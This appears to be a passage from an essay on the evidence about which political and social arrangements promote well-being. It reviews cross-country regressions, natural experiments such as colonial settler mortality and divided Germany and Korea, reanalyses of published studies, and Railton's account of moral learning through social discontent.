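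The results also depend on which income estimates are used. With two colleagues, Sala-i-Martin later refined the method into a formal way of averaging over models, which they applied to 67 variables in 88 countries. Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, repeated the procedure with successive editions of the Penn World Table, a standard set of income estimates. They compared two editions covering the same years, 1960 to 1996. Of the 23 variables that counted as robust in at least one edition, 13 did so in only one, although only the income estimates had changed. The malaria finding, which others had used to estimate what the disease costs economies, held in an earlier edition but in neither of these two.

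Dani Rodrik's *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (2012) raises an objection that more accurate data would not meet. Governments often choose policies in response to how the economy is doing. Suppose two countries would each grow by 4% a year if their banks lent sensibly, but bad lending lowers growth by one percentage point in country A and three in country B. Each government subsidises the industries that banks neglect, in proportion to the problem, and the subsidies restore half the lost growth. A then grows by 3.5% with small subsidies, and B by 2.5% with large ones. A regression over countries like these would show larger subsidies going with slower growth, although the subsidies raised growth from 3% to 3.5% in A and from 1% to 2.5% in B.

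Governments that slowed their economies by subsidising their friends would produce the same negative coefficient. Rodrik concludes that when policy responds systematically to economic or political aims, the regression does not show whether the policy works or whether the government means well. Country fixed effects would help if each country's lending problem never changed, but governments often act because a problem has got worse.

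### Democracy and growth

Income is only a stand-in for flourishing, but records of it go back much further than records of life satisfaction, and researchers have studied how democracy affects it with unusual care. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. GDP per person averaged about $8,100 in the years when countries were democracies and $2,100 in the years when they were not (in 2000 dollars). Child mortality was 33 per 1,000 births in democracies and 77 elsewhere.

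These gaps alone show little, for the reasons already given. Acemoglu and colleagues counted a country as a democracy only when several sources agreed, to avoid treating small fluctuations in a democracy index as changes of regime. This left 122 democratisations and 71 reversals. They found that GDP tends to dip just before a country becomes a democracy, a pattern that earlier panel studies had largely overlooked. Economic crises seem to weaken autocrats. The dip breaks the assumption of parallel trends, since the countries about to democratise were already doing worse than the others. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that it may explain why earlier studies of growth rates tended to find that democracy helps, while studies of the level of GDP generally found no effect.

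Their remedy was to add GDP in each of the previous four years to a regression with country and year constants. It compares a country that democratised after a slump with others that had a similar slump and stayed as they were. Democracy raised GDP per person by about 0.79% in a given year. Since about 96.3% of any gain carries over from one year to the next, the gains from a lasting democracy build up to

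0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

in the long run, most of it within 25 to 30 years. The standard error, which measures how far chance could move an estimate, is 7.2 points, so the usual 95% range runs from about 7% to 35%. The division makes the result sensitive to the carry-over rate. At 95% it would be 16%, and at 97.3% it would be 29%. Across twelve versions of the regression, with different estimators and numbers of past years, the long-run effect ranged from 10% to 36%, and in six of them it was less than two standard errors from zero.

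The paper also uses two other methods. One estimates each country's chance of democratising from its past GDP and gives a gain of 20 to 25%. The other uses regional waves of democratisation as an instrumental variable and gives about 25% after 25 years. The paper presents this agreement as support for its main result. But the first method relies on much the same assumption as the main regression, that countries with similar recent GDP would have followed similar paths under the same regime, so both could be wrong for the same reason. The regional waves give more independent evidence, as long as nothing else that affects growth arrived with them.

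Eberhardt, in a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, showed that dropping a few deliberately chosen observations changes the results. When he allowed the effect to differ between countries and accounted for strong links between their economies, he still found a positive long-run effect, but about half as large. The original regression also assumes that losing democracy has an equal and opposite effect to gaining it. Imai, Kim and Wang (2023), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data*, estimated the two effects separately. They found that losing democracy clearly reduced GDP, while gaining it had little detectable effect over the first few years, which suggests that the original finding is as much about defending democracies as about founding them.

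Some doubts remain. A reforming elite may open the economy and hold elections in the same year, which would make the effects of the two hard to separate. Controlling for past GDP accounts for slumps that bring down dictators, but not for rulers who concede elections because they expect the economy to grow. The sample is also selective, because it includes a country only in years for which the World Bank has a GDP figure, and wars and closed regimes leave gaps.

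"Democracy Does Cause Growth" also estimates something narrower than its title suggests. By its measure, the average electoral democracy is closer to Bangladesh or Nepal than to Denmark, and Acemoglu and colleagues remark that democratising North Korea would not turn it into South Korea. Still, the old worry that democracy holds back poor countries looks weak. They found no sign of this, although democracy's effect was larger where more people had been to secondary school.

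### The size of the state and life satisfaction

Studies of the welfare state and life satisfaction have reached opposite conclusions. In *The Bigger the Better?*, Christian Bjørnskov, Axel Dreher and Justina Fischer (2007) compared 74 countries and found that people were less satisfied with their lives where governments spent more. The pattern was stronger in countries with left-leaning electorates and weaker where government was effective, but the latter held only if the state was small. In *Politics, Markets, and Life Satisfaction*, Benjamin Radcliff (2001) found that people in rich democracies were more satisfied where the welfare state was more generous. Radcliff, Patrick Flavin and Alexander Pacek (2014) found the same among both rich and poor citizens in *Assessing the Impact of the Size and Scope of Government on Human Well-Being*, which covered 21 industrial democracies from 1981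 to 2007.

Both findings can describe their data correctly, because the studies compared different countries. Radcliff asks about countries such as Denmark, France and the United States, which all have competent tax offices and working courts. The sample of 74 adds poor countries and former communist ones. Around 2000, people in much of the former Soviet bloc were very unhappy after a decade of economic collapse, and many of them lived under states that had inherited large payrolls. In such a sample, the size of the state may reflect a country's past more than what its government does for people now. A researcher can add a marker for former communist countries, but it removes only their average difference from the rest, and the 1990s went very differently in Estonia and Ukraine.

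The two studies also measured the role of the state differently. Bjørnskov, Dreher and Fischer's result concerns government spending, especially what governments spend on running themselves and their services. Radcliff's 2001 study used an index of how far pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefits let people live decently without paid work. A country can score high on one measure and low on the other if, for example, it spends heavily on soldiers and officials but pays little to people who lose their jobs.

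The choice of controls matters as much. Each person's income is a mediator, because a welfare state works partly by moving money to people who have little. A regression that holds personal income constant leaves out that benefit. National income is probably both a mediator and a confounder. High taxes may make a country poorer, but rich countries can also afford larger states and are happier for other reasons, so a regression can give a biased estimate whether or not it includes national income.

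Trust is the most obvious remaining confounder among rich democracies. Scandinavians had unusually high trust in one another and their officials, which may have made them both content and willing to pay high taxes. Causation can also run from the economy to the size of government, even within a single country. Spending as a share of GDP rises automatically in a recession, because GDP falls. If a government spends 40 out of a national income of 100 and income drops to 95, its share rises to about 42% with no extra spending. People become less satisfied in recessions, so a regression with country fixed effects can make a growing state look harmful. Restricting a study to countries that stayed rich and democratic can also introduce selection bias, because it leaves out any country where heavy spending helped ruin the economy.

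### Income inequality and well-being

Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argued in *The Spirit Level* (2009) that inequality is bad for nearly everyone. They plotted rich countries, and the American states, by income inequality and found that the more unequal ones had more mental illness, shorter lives and more violence. Their explanation was that larger gaps in income make people more anxious about their status and less trusting. De Schutter and Pickett (2024) concluded that governments worried about mental illness should focus on reducing inequality instead of raising GDP.

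Plots of a few dozen countries cannot separate the effect of inequality from the many other differences between countries such as Japan and the United States. Later researchers mostly used multilevel data, which cover many individuals living in areas with different levels of inequality. *No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (Sommet, Fillon and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) combined 168 such studies, with about 11.4 million participants in 38,335 geographical units. This meta-analysis averaged the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. People in more unequal areas did not report lower well-being. Their mental health at first looked worse, but this association was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings.

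The averages hid some differences. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income samples. It was also associated with lower well-being where inflation was high and higher well-being where inflation was low. The team reproduced these patterns in the Gallup World Poll, with up to two million respondents. One possible explanation for the inflation result is that people see inequality as a sign of opportunity when prices are stable and as a sign of unfairness when their wages buy less each month, but the data do not test this.

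The team judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias using ROBINS-E, a checklist for studies without random assignment. Combining millions of people does not remove a bias that the studies share. The combined results still suggest that the strong general claim lacks support, because the same checklists give reason to doubt the harmful results as well as the null ones. The null findings also scored higher than the negative ones on GRADE, a scale for certainty of evidence.

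Defenders of Wilkinson and Pickett have at least two replies, one of which concerns scale. The units averaged about 300 participants each, so many were probably much smaller than countries. Wilkinson and Pickett have long argued that inequality does harm at the level of whole societies. A district where everybody is equally poor has no income inequality, but its residents know how the rich live elsewhere. This is a fair objection to the studies of small areas, although studies of whole societies have few cases and more confounders.

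The other reply is that status anxiety depends on the inequality people notice. *Mind the gap* (2025), a study of 71 countries, found that perceived inequality predicted well-being better than measured inequality did. But reverse causation is hard to rule out here, since unhappy people may well see more unfairness around them.

The meta-analysis is also less informative about redistribution than its title might suggest. Studies of this kind usually hold each person's own income constant, so they estimate whether living among unequal people harms someone who earns the same either way. Suppose satisfaction rises by one point whenever income doubles, and nobody cares what anyone else earns. Two people with incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 will then average 0.32 points less than two people with $50,000 each, because an extra dollar adds less to the richer person's satisfaction. A regression that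 holds income constant would find no effect of inequality here, although sharing the same total equally would raise average satisfaction. Poverty is also a confounder whenever the controls for income are crude, since unequal areas often contain many poor people.

Poor mental health can widen income gaps, because depressed people lose jobs and earnings. Ambitious, healthy graduates also move to expensive cities with very unequal incomes, which makes those places look better for well-being than they are. Household surveys usually miss prisoners and people sleeping rough, and including them might make unequal places look worse.

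### When people use the same scale differently

Comparing satisfaction across countries assumes that a rating of 7 means the same thing in each. Suppose people in countries C and D are equally happy, but people in C think it polite not to boast, so they report a point less than they feel. If C is an autocracy, a cross-country regression will count the missing point as an effect of its regime. There is some reason to expect such differences. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the middle of rating scales more often than American and Canadian students did.

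In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents rated their say higher, although Mexicans had recently voted a ruling party out of power and the Chinese had no such elections. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short stories about imaginary people with more or less influence over their government. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a character who had none. After the researchers adjusted for how people rated the stories, Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

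These stories, called anchoring vignettes, help only if people rate imaginary characters by the standard they apply to themselves and everyone understands the stories in the same way. Neither condition is certain to hold. Still, the Chinese case shows that standards can differ enough to reverse a comparison between two countries.

Country fixed effects remove a constant habit of reporting one point too few, because the habit affects a country's scores equally before and after a reform. They do not help if the reform changes the habit. Citizens who get the vote may come to expect more from life and from their government, and so rate the same circumstances 6 instead of 7. A panel regression would then show elections lowering satisfaction when only people's standards have changed. Fixed effects also do not correct for one population using a narrower part of the scale than another. The same improvement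 might raise the average by half a point in a country where answers range from 0 to 10, but by a quarter of a point where nearly everyone answers between 4 and 7.

### Following the same people

Most of the surveys behind these findings question a new sample of people each time. The Global Flourishing Study instead aims to return to the same people every year for five years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) published its first results, from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, in *The Global Flourishing Study*. Participants rated their happiness and life satisfaction, health, sense of meaning, character, relationships and financial security from 0 to 10. These ratings cover more of what Boyd called human goods than a single question about satisfaction can.

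Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest. Rich countries tended to do well on financial security but often did worse than poorer ones on meaning and relationships. In many countries young adults scored lower than older people. Japan's low score may partly reflect how people there tend to answer rating scales. But answering habits would not explain why countries rank differently on different components of the index, unless people use the scale differently for meaning than for money.

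These first results come from a single round of interviews, so they have the limits of any cross-sectional study. Some also depend on recollections of childhood. Adults who remembered a good relationship with their parents were flourishing more, but happy adults may remember their parents more kindly.

Later survey rounds will allow better comparisons. To learn whether joining a club makes people feel less lonely, researchers can start with people who were equally lonely in the first year, see who joined a club in the second, and compare the loneliness of joiners and non-joiners in the third. This deals with much of the problem that sociable people join clubs because they were never lonely. Comparing each person with their earlier self also removes the effect of stable traits, such as temperament or a habit of giving modest scores. When people drop out, researchers at least know how they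 were faring at the last interview, whereas surveys that draw a new sample each time cannot show that unhappy people have emigrated. A divorce or an illness between interviews can still mislead researchers, since it might change both loneliness and the urge to join a club.

We can learn much less from the study about national institutions, because its 200,000 participants live in only 22 countries. With so few countries, a correlation between a national institution and flourishing has to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a few years leave little time to observe constitutional change. If one of the 22 governments abolished elections during the study, researchers would have interviews with the same citizens from before and after, but they would still have to decide which of the other 21 countries had been on a similar course.

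## Historical natural experiments with colonies, cantons and divided nations

Panel regressions are weak where confounders change over time or arrangements rarely change. Researchers have therefore searched history for natural experiments, events that gave some people one arrangement and others another for reasons arguably unrelated to how either group would otherwise have fared. Diseases, lines on maps and population thresholds have all helped decide which government people lived under, and researchers have developed methods to exploit each, although Mill thought nations never allow a fair comparison of this kind.

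The methods still need assumptions that the data cannot prove, but a researcher using a natural experiment has to defend a claim about one event, and historians can help check that claim.

### Settler deaths in the colonies

Countries whose governments seldom seize property are usually rich. Secure property may encourage people to invest, but rich countries can also afford better courts, and climate or something else may affect both. In 2001 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tried to isolate the effect of property rights with an instrumental variable, a factor assumed to affect a country's wealth only through its effect on property rights. They used the death rate that Europeans faced in each colony.

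Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) restated their reasoning in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*. Where Europeans could expect to survive, they settled and tried to reproduce the institutions they knew, including protection for private property and limits on rulers. Where disease made this too dangerous, the colonial powers were more likely to set up states for extracting wealth. Both kinds of institution tended to last, so settlers' risk of dying of fever should help predict how secure property is now.

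The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how far the instrument shifts the arrangement. Among 64 former colonies, a death rate 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale) went with 0.61 points less protection against expropriation, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Estimate how far the instrument shifts the outcome. The same rise in the death rate went with income per person about 43% lower, which is 0.57 on a logarithmic scale.
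3. Divide the second result by the first. If the death rate lowered income only by making property less secure, one point of protection is worth 0.57 / 0.61 ≈ 0.93. This multiplies income by about 2.5.

An ordinary regression of income on protection gives about 0.52, which multiplies income by only 1.7.

Researchers can use the data to check whether an instrument shifts the social arrangement. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science* that a researcher with a single instrument cannot directly test the assumptions that it affects the outcome only through the arrangement and that nothing else affects both the instrument and the outcome. Support for these assumptions has to come from what is known about the historical event.

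In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a comment on the 2001 article, Albouy (2012) checked the sources of the death rates. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their borders. For the other 36, the three economists had used a rate from a place they judged to have similar diseases. Mali's rate was 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers, because yellow fever had killed about half of an expedition in two months and they multiplied the toll by six. The rate can exceed 1,000 because the calculation assumes that the army replaces its dead. They gave Niger a rate of 400, and Angola and Uganda 280, although all these figures came from campaigns in western Mali. Albouy thinks they had misread old colonial names for the territory. They based the rates for 16 Latin American countries on 19 deaths among bishops, multiplying the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to match the rate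 for French soldiers in Mexico.

He also objected that they had mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who drank worse water, had poorer shelter and died of disease far more often. Countries that are now poor and have insecure property were more likely to be assigned a campaign rate, so this error would produce the predicted pattern even if the theory were false. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and allowed for the type of source, the 0.61 in step 1 fell to 0.35, and to 0.14 with controls for latitude and continent. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

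Acemoglu and colleagues replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60% of the sample despite good evidence about those places, and had classified campaigns inconsistently. They agreed that epidemics had inflated the highest rates, so they capped every rate at 250 per 1,000, a figure that a leading nineteenth-century authority had given for the unhealthiest postings. They found that with the cap, the link holds even among the 28 countries Albouy kept. He objected that the cap removes much of the variation within Africa and puts more weight on doubtful contrasts, such as that between Argentina and the United States. In another comment, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Auer (2007) tried to get round the disputed records by predicting death rates from the geography of disease. This requires the further assumption that geography affected institutions only through mortality.

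The cap seems sensible, since a death rate of 400 would have deterred settlers about as much as one of 2,940. But if the result depends on how researchers treat a few dozen old army records, those records cannot support a precise estimate.

Better records would not answer an objection that Edward Glaeser and three co-authors raised in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Settlers brought their laws, but also schooling and skills that may have made the colonies rich. Albouy makes a similar point about Canada, New Zealand and the United States, where Europeans "imported their entire civilization". If so, the death rate affects income by a second route, and step 3 attributes the effects of everything the settlers brought to property rights.

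A weak instrument magnifies the error that arises when the death rate affects income other than through property rights. Suppose that a one-unit rise in the death rate lowers income by 0.1 on the logarithmic scale for another reason, perhaps because malaria still makes people ill. If the same rise lowers the protection of property by 0.61, the error adds 0.1 / 0.61 ≈ 0.16 to the estimated effect of protection. If it lowers protection by only 0.14, the error adds 0.71, so a one-unit improvement in protection would appear to double a country's income even if it had no effect.

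The estimate also measures only the income of people who live in these countries now. In Australia and the United States, most of them descend from people who arrived after colonisation began, and disease, war and dispossession killed much of the earlier population. Even a correct estimate would therefore not show that settlement was good for the people already there.

### Places on either side of a line

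Lal and colleagues mention a Swedish reform that made a municipality's form of democracy depend on its population. Such a rule allows a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the law requires every town with at least 1,500 residents to hold referendums. Towns of 50,000 differ from villages in many ways, but a town of 1,510 should be much like one of 1,490.

A researcher plots average life satisfaction against population for towns near the threshold of 1,500 people. She fits one line to the towns below the threshold and another to the towns above it, then compares the satisfaction each line gives at 1,500. If the line for smaller towns gives 6.4 and the line for larger towns gives 6.7, she estimates that referendums raise satisfaction by 0.3 points.

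The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the threshold. This would fail if towns of 1,500 also became entitled to a grant, or if mayors inflated their population counts to reach it. A researcher can check whether suspiciously many towns are just above the threshold and whether their recorded characteristics jump there, but she cannot check characteristics that nobody recorded. The estimate also applies only to towns of about 1,500 people. Since few towns are that close to any threshold, many such studies are too small to detect an effect of plausible size.

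Researchers can use a border as a threshold and compare people on either side of it. Between 1573 and 1812, under a system called the *mita*, Spanish rulers forced many communities in the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In 2010 the economist Melissa Dell compared districts just inside and just outside the old *mita* boundary in Peru, concentrating on a stretch where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar on both sides. She found that households inside now consume about a quarter less and that more of their children have stunted growth. Her conclusion still depends on the assumption that colonial officials did not draw the line along some other difference that matters today.

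### Referendums in the Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons share a national government and a currency, but some make it much easier than others for citizens to challenge laws and public spending. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer combined a survey of about 6,000 residents with an index of these rights that runs from 1 to 6. Among people with similar incomes and other personal characteristics, each extra point on the index was associated with an increase of about 2.8 percentage points in the share who were very satisfied with their lives.

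Foreign residents cannot vote in most of these ballots but live under the resulting policies, and the association was weaker among them. Frey and Stutzer inferred that people benefit from taking part in decisions as well as from their results. For a naturalist, this is evidence about whether a vote helps to meet a need for control over one's own life. But foreigners differ from citizens in other ways. Many moved to a canton for work, for example, and may compare their lives with the ones they left behind.

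David Dorn, Justina Fischer and two co-authors later re-examined the question with newer Swiss data and found that the link weakened once they controlled for language and religion. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker referendum rights than German-speaking ones. If French speakers are less content, or rate their satisfaction more cautiously, the index will predict satisfaction even if referendums have no effect on it. Language and religion divided the Swiss long before the modern referendum existed, so they are much more likely to be confounders than mediators.

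The cantons allow a sharper comparison than either study's main regression. The language border runs through Bern, Fribourg and Valais, so in each of these cantons French and German speakers live under the same constitution. If the two groups differ in satisfaction as much within these cantons as they do between cantons, referendums explain little of the difference. One could also compare people who speak the same language on either side of a cantonal border. A before-and-after comparison would have few reforms to work with, because there are only 26 cantons and their rules change slowly.

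### Germany and Korea

Boyd regarded the first socialist societies as a source of data on egalitarian practices. Germany appears to provide one such society along with a control group, because it split in 1949 into a communist East and a capitalist West, which reunited in 1990. Researchers have used the division to estimate how communism affected incomes, political preferences and views on gender roles.

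East and West Germans were never alike enough for a simple comparison. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found that many social and economic characteristics already differed across the future border before the Second World War. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two regions differently. A fifth of the East's population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed.

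Such migration can create an income gap by itself. Suppose the East has 100 people, the West has 300, and the average income is 10 on both sides. If 20 easterners who would earn 15 anywhere move west, the average becomes 8.75 in the East and about 10.3 in the West, even if communism had no effect on what anybody earned.

Pre-war records help account for the earlier differences, because they allow a difference-in-differences calculation like the one for countries A and B. Suppose that before the division 45% of women had jobs in what became East Germany and 35% in what became West Germany, and that in 1989 the figures were 80% and 50%. Subtracting the original 10-point gap from the later 30-point gap gives an estimated effect of 20 points.

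The parallel trends assumption here is that an undivided Germany would still have had a gap of 10 points in 1989, which the data cannot prove. If records from several pre-war dates showed a stable gap, the assumption would be more believable, but they would not remove the effects of the war, the occupation or the exodus.

Becker and colleagues recommend reading the whole literature more cautiously. Small differences between East and West call for more caution than large ones. Just after reunification, output per person in the East was less than half the western level, though the East had not been a poor region by German standards before the war. Earlier differences and selective migration could explain only part of such a gap. But if easterners are a few percentage points more favourable to state welfare, differences from before 1945 could explain all of it. A large annual survey began interviewing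 East Germans in June 1990, a few months before reunification, so researchers can also follow the same people as western institutions arrived. The mass unemployment of the early 1990s confounds that comparison, unless one counts it as part of the effect.

Korea is a cleaner case because it had been a single state with one language for centuries. In August 1945 two American officers hurriedly chose the 38th parallel as the line between the American and Soviet occupation zones, and the border has stayed near it since the Korean War. Today South Koreans have more than twenty times the income of North Koreans, by South Korean estimates, and live about ten years longer. The north had started with much of the peninsula's heavy industry and electricity generation, so correcting for that head start would make the estimated benefit of southern arrangements larger. Hundreds of thousands of northerners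 fled south, as in Germany, but selective migration on that scale could not produce a twentyfold difference in income.

Comparing North and South Korea does not show which arrangement caused their different outcomes. North Korea combined state ownership with rule by one family, a huge army and isolation from most foreign trade. South Korea was not a democracy for most of its decades of fastest growth, and held its first free presidential election of the modern era in 1987. Glaeser and his co-authors used Korea to argue that a dictatorship can choose policies that make people richer. The comparison is therefore good evidence against North Korea's combination of arrangements, which few countries would consider adopting, but poor evidence about the effects of elections.

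### Patterns in space that resemble the effects of history

The work on settler deaths and the *mita* belongs to a literature on historical persistence, which links present incomes or attitudes to conditions in the same places centuries ago. Many of its results look very strong by the usual measure, the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. When there is no effect, the t-statistic should be above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time, but persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5.

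Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed how easily large t-statistics arise by chance. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values independently, so history had no effect, but neighbouring towns got similar values, as in real data. With ordinary standard errors, the t-statistic exceeded 2 in 38% of simulations and 4 in 8%. An average over towns this similar to their neighbours has about 20 times the variance of an average over independent towns, so for estimating an average, the 250 towns contain about as much information as 12 independent ones.

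Large-scale geographic trends can also produce misleading correlations. In Italy, for example, many things change steadily from north to south, so almost any medieval variable with a north–south pattern will predict modern income. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for such trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost statistical significance.

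Conley and Kelly then examined one leading regression from each of 30 studies. When they added only simple controls for location, about a third of the results stopped being significant. One of these was the regression on settler deaths, where the probability of a link at least that strong arising by chance rose from close to zero to 25%. For the study of the Peruvian *mita*, that probability rose from 0.1% to 32%. When Conley and Kelly used more flexible controls for location and standard errors that allow for similarity over long distances, only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level.

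Two defenses of the studies deserve weight. First, if colonial powers treated whole continents differently, controlling for region removes much of the effect that researchers wanted to measure. Second, the corrected test usually divides the map into only four large clusters, so a t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to count as significant. A real but moderate effect would often fail. Conley and Kelly accept that the legacies of history may be as large as proponents think, but conclude that the data cannot settle the question. They also stress that a fragile regression does not discredit the rest of the article it came from.

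The econometricians Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson have since developed ways to detect strong dependence between neighbouring places. The summary *Mueller and Watson (Econometrica, 2024)* explains that this dependence can produce falsely significant results even after the usual corrections. Economists avoid a similar problem in data collected over time by analysing year-to-year changes instead of levels, and spatial data may need a comparable transformation before analysis.

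### Published studies under stricter tests

Colonial history may be an unusually difficult subject, so it helps to know how the same methods perform across a whole field. Lal and colleagues collected 114 instrumental-variable articles published in three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2022. They could reproduce the main result of only 67, mainly because data were missing for many of the others. These 67 articles contained 70 separate designs.

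*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023; published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2026) did the same for 49 studies that followed countries, regions, counties, politicians or other units over time. Researchers have since used replicated studies like these to test AI agents.

| Reanalysis | Design | Significant at 5% in original form | Significant under stricter tests |
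|---|---|---|---|
| Lal and colleagues | Instrumental variables | 90% of 70 designs | 65–83%, depending on the test |
| Chiu and colleagues | Panels with constants for unit and time | 48 of 49 studies | 37 of 49 if effects may vary; 8 of 42 if trends may also differ mildly |
| Conley and Kelly | Persistence regressions | 29 of 30 studies | 2 of 30 |

The instrumental variable estimates lost significance mainly because researchers had understated their uncertainty. These estimates are ratios, which become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. The standard error was typically 3.8 times as large as in the ordinary regression, so an estimate had to be much larger to count as significant, which encourages researchers to publish the large ones.

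The size of the estimates is more worrying than their uncertainty. Researchers usually use an instrument because they suspect an ordinary regression exaggerates the effect. Yet the instrumental variable estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 68 of the 70 designs, and at least five times as large in 24. The economist Alberto Alesina asked an audience in 2016 why this always happened in political economy.

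One innocent explanation for a larger instrumental estimate is that the arrangement is measured badly, so an ordinary regression understates its effect and a good instrument corrects this. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson offered this explanation in 2001 for why their own estimate was nearly twice the ordinary one. But Lal and colleagues found that the gap was largest where the instrument was weakest. This pattern held only for instruments drawn from history, geography, weather and similar sources, and the gap almost disappeared where an experimenter had assigned the instrument at random. Bad measurement alone would not obviously produce this difference, but instruments that affect the outcome by a second route would. Rainfall on election day, for instance, may be as good as random, but it can affect politics in several ways.

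The panel studies had a problem that the two-country example of difference-in-differences hides, because real reforms happen at different times. Suppose two regions adopt the same reform a year apart, and neither would have changed without it:

| Mean satisfaction | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region (reform in year 2) | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Late region (reform in year 3) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

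The reform raised satisfaction in both regions. From year 1 to year 2, the early region gained 1 point and the late region gained nothing, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of +1. From year 2 to year 3, the late region gained 1 point when it adopted the reform, but the early region gained 2 because its reform was still taking effect. Using the early region as the comparison group therefore makes the reform appear to have lowered satisfaction by 1 point. A regression with a constant for each region and each year averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of zero.

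Newer methods avoid using places that have already reformed as a comparison group. One of them predicts how each place would have fared without the reform, using only observations from places and times without it, and subtracts the prediction from what happened. When Chiu and colleagues applied this method, every estimate kept its sign, and the typical estimate hardly changed. They conclude that complete reversals like the one in the example are rare in practice. However, the estimates became less certain, and the number that were not statistically significant rose from 1 to 12.

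The parallel trends assumption was the larger weakness. In at least six of the 49 studies, the places that later reformed were already clearly diverging from the others. For 42 studies with enough earlier data, Chiu and colleagues tested whether the result would survive if trends after the reform differed slightly. They subtracted the gap that remained just before the reform, then let the bias change from one period to the next by up to half the largest change seen before the reform. Only 8 results (19%) were still distinguishable from zero. One of the sturdier results was that Asian donors gave a larger share of contributions in American congressional elections when an Asian candidate ran. It would hold unless the bias changed between periods by more than 2.5 times the largest earlier change.

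A result that fails this test may still be true. Chiu and colleagues stress that most of the 42 studies were too small to rule out a mild difference in trends, and that few researchers plan for a test this strict. Larger samples would help, but Chiu and colleagues also want researchers to explain why a reform arrived when it did and to show that its timing was unrelated to existing trends in the outcome. Large samples and unrelated timing are both hard to find for the arrangements that matter most to a naturalist. The typical study in their collection followed 317 units, and there are fewer than 200 countries. Governments also tend to change constitutions in response to crises, when the outcomes are already moving.

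## Moral change in history and the abolition of slavery

Governments often reform because people are already discontented. This undermines panel regressions, which assume that the places that reform would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) argues that the same discontent can help societies learn about right and wrong. When an arrangement neglects some people's interests, they tend to become discontented and press others to change it. A society could then improve its morals without anyone estimating an effect, much as people learned which plants to avoid before anyone understood poisons.

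### From one person's wants to social unrest

Railton, a naturalist like Boyd, begins with what is good for one person. Because people often want things that harm them, he imagines a version of the person who knows all the relevant facts, pictures them vividly and reasons without error. The person's objective interests are what this informed version would want the actual person to want, given the actual person's circumstances. The informed version's wants for herself do not define those interests. For example, she has no use for more information but would want her ignorant self to seek it.

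His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Clear fluids are good for him because of the state of his body, and imagining an informed Lonnie is only a way of describing this.

Lonnie can come to want clear drinks without ever hearing of dehydration. He happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up, feels better and buys more. After several such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. He thinks something like it must exist, since creatures whose wants strayed too far from their needs would have died out. He also thinks it is unreliable, because people can live a normal lifespan without discovering some of their most basic interests, and a culture can pass on harmful wants as easily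 as useful ones.

Moral questions arise when several people's interests are at stake. Railton defines moral rightness as social rationality, meaning what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. This requires comparing one person's interests with another's. He assumes that people who could fully imagine both lives would mostly agree on whose loss would matter more.

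Societies then learn in roughly the way Lonnie does:

1. An arrangement discounts the interests of some group.
2. Its members' lives go badly in ways they can feel. They lose morale and obey less willingly, perhaps while everyone, including them, still believes the society is just.
3. They find allies and rebel, strike or campaign.
4. Others give their interests more weight, and the society's norms move closer to social rationality.

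Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates, and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. Historians have often found rebels trying to recover a customary right that a landlord or ruler had taken away, so they need not be aiming at a fairer society.

He names several conditions under which the process breaks down. Socialisation or narrow experience may keep people from wanting what they lack. A group may be too scattered or too weak to act together, or may face overwhelming repression. Children and future generations can never take the third step, so they depend on others who identify with them. The same is true of animals. This matters for anyone who hopes to apply lessons from abolition to farming, as the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, has tried to do.

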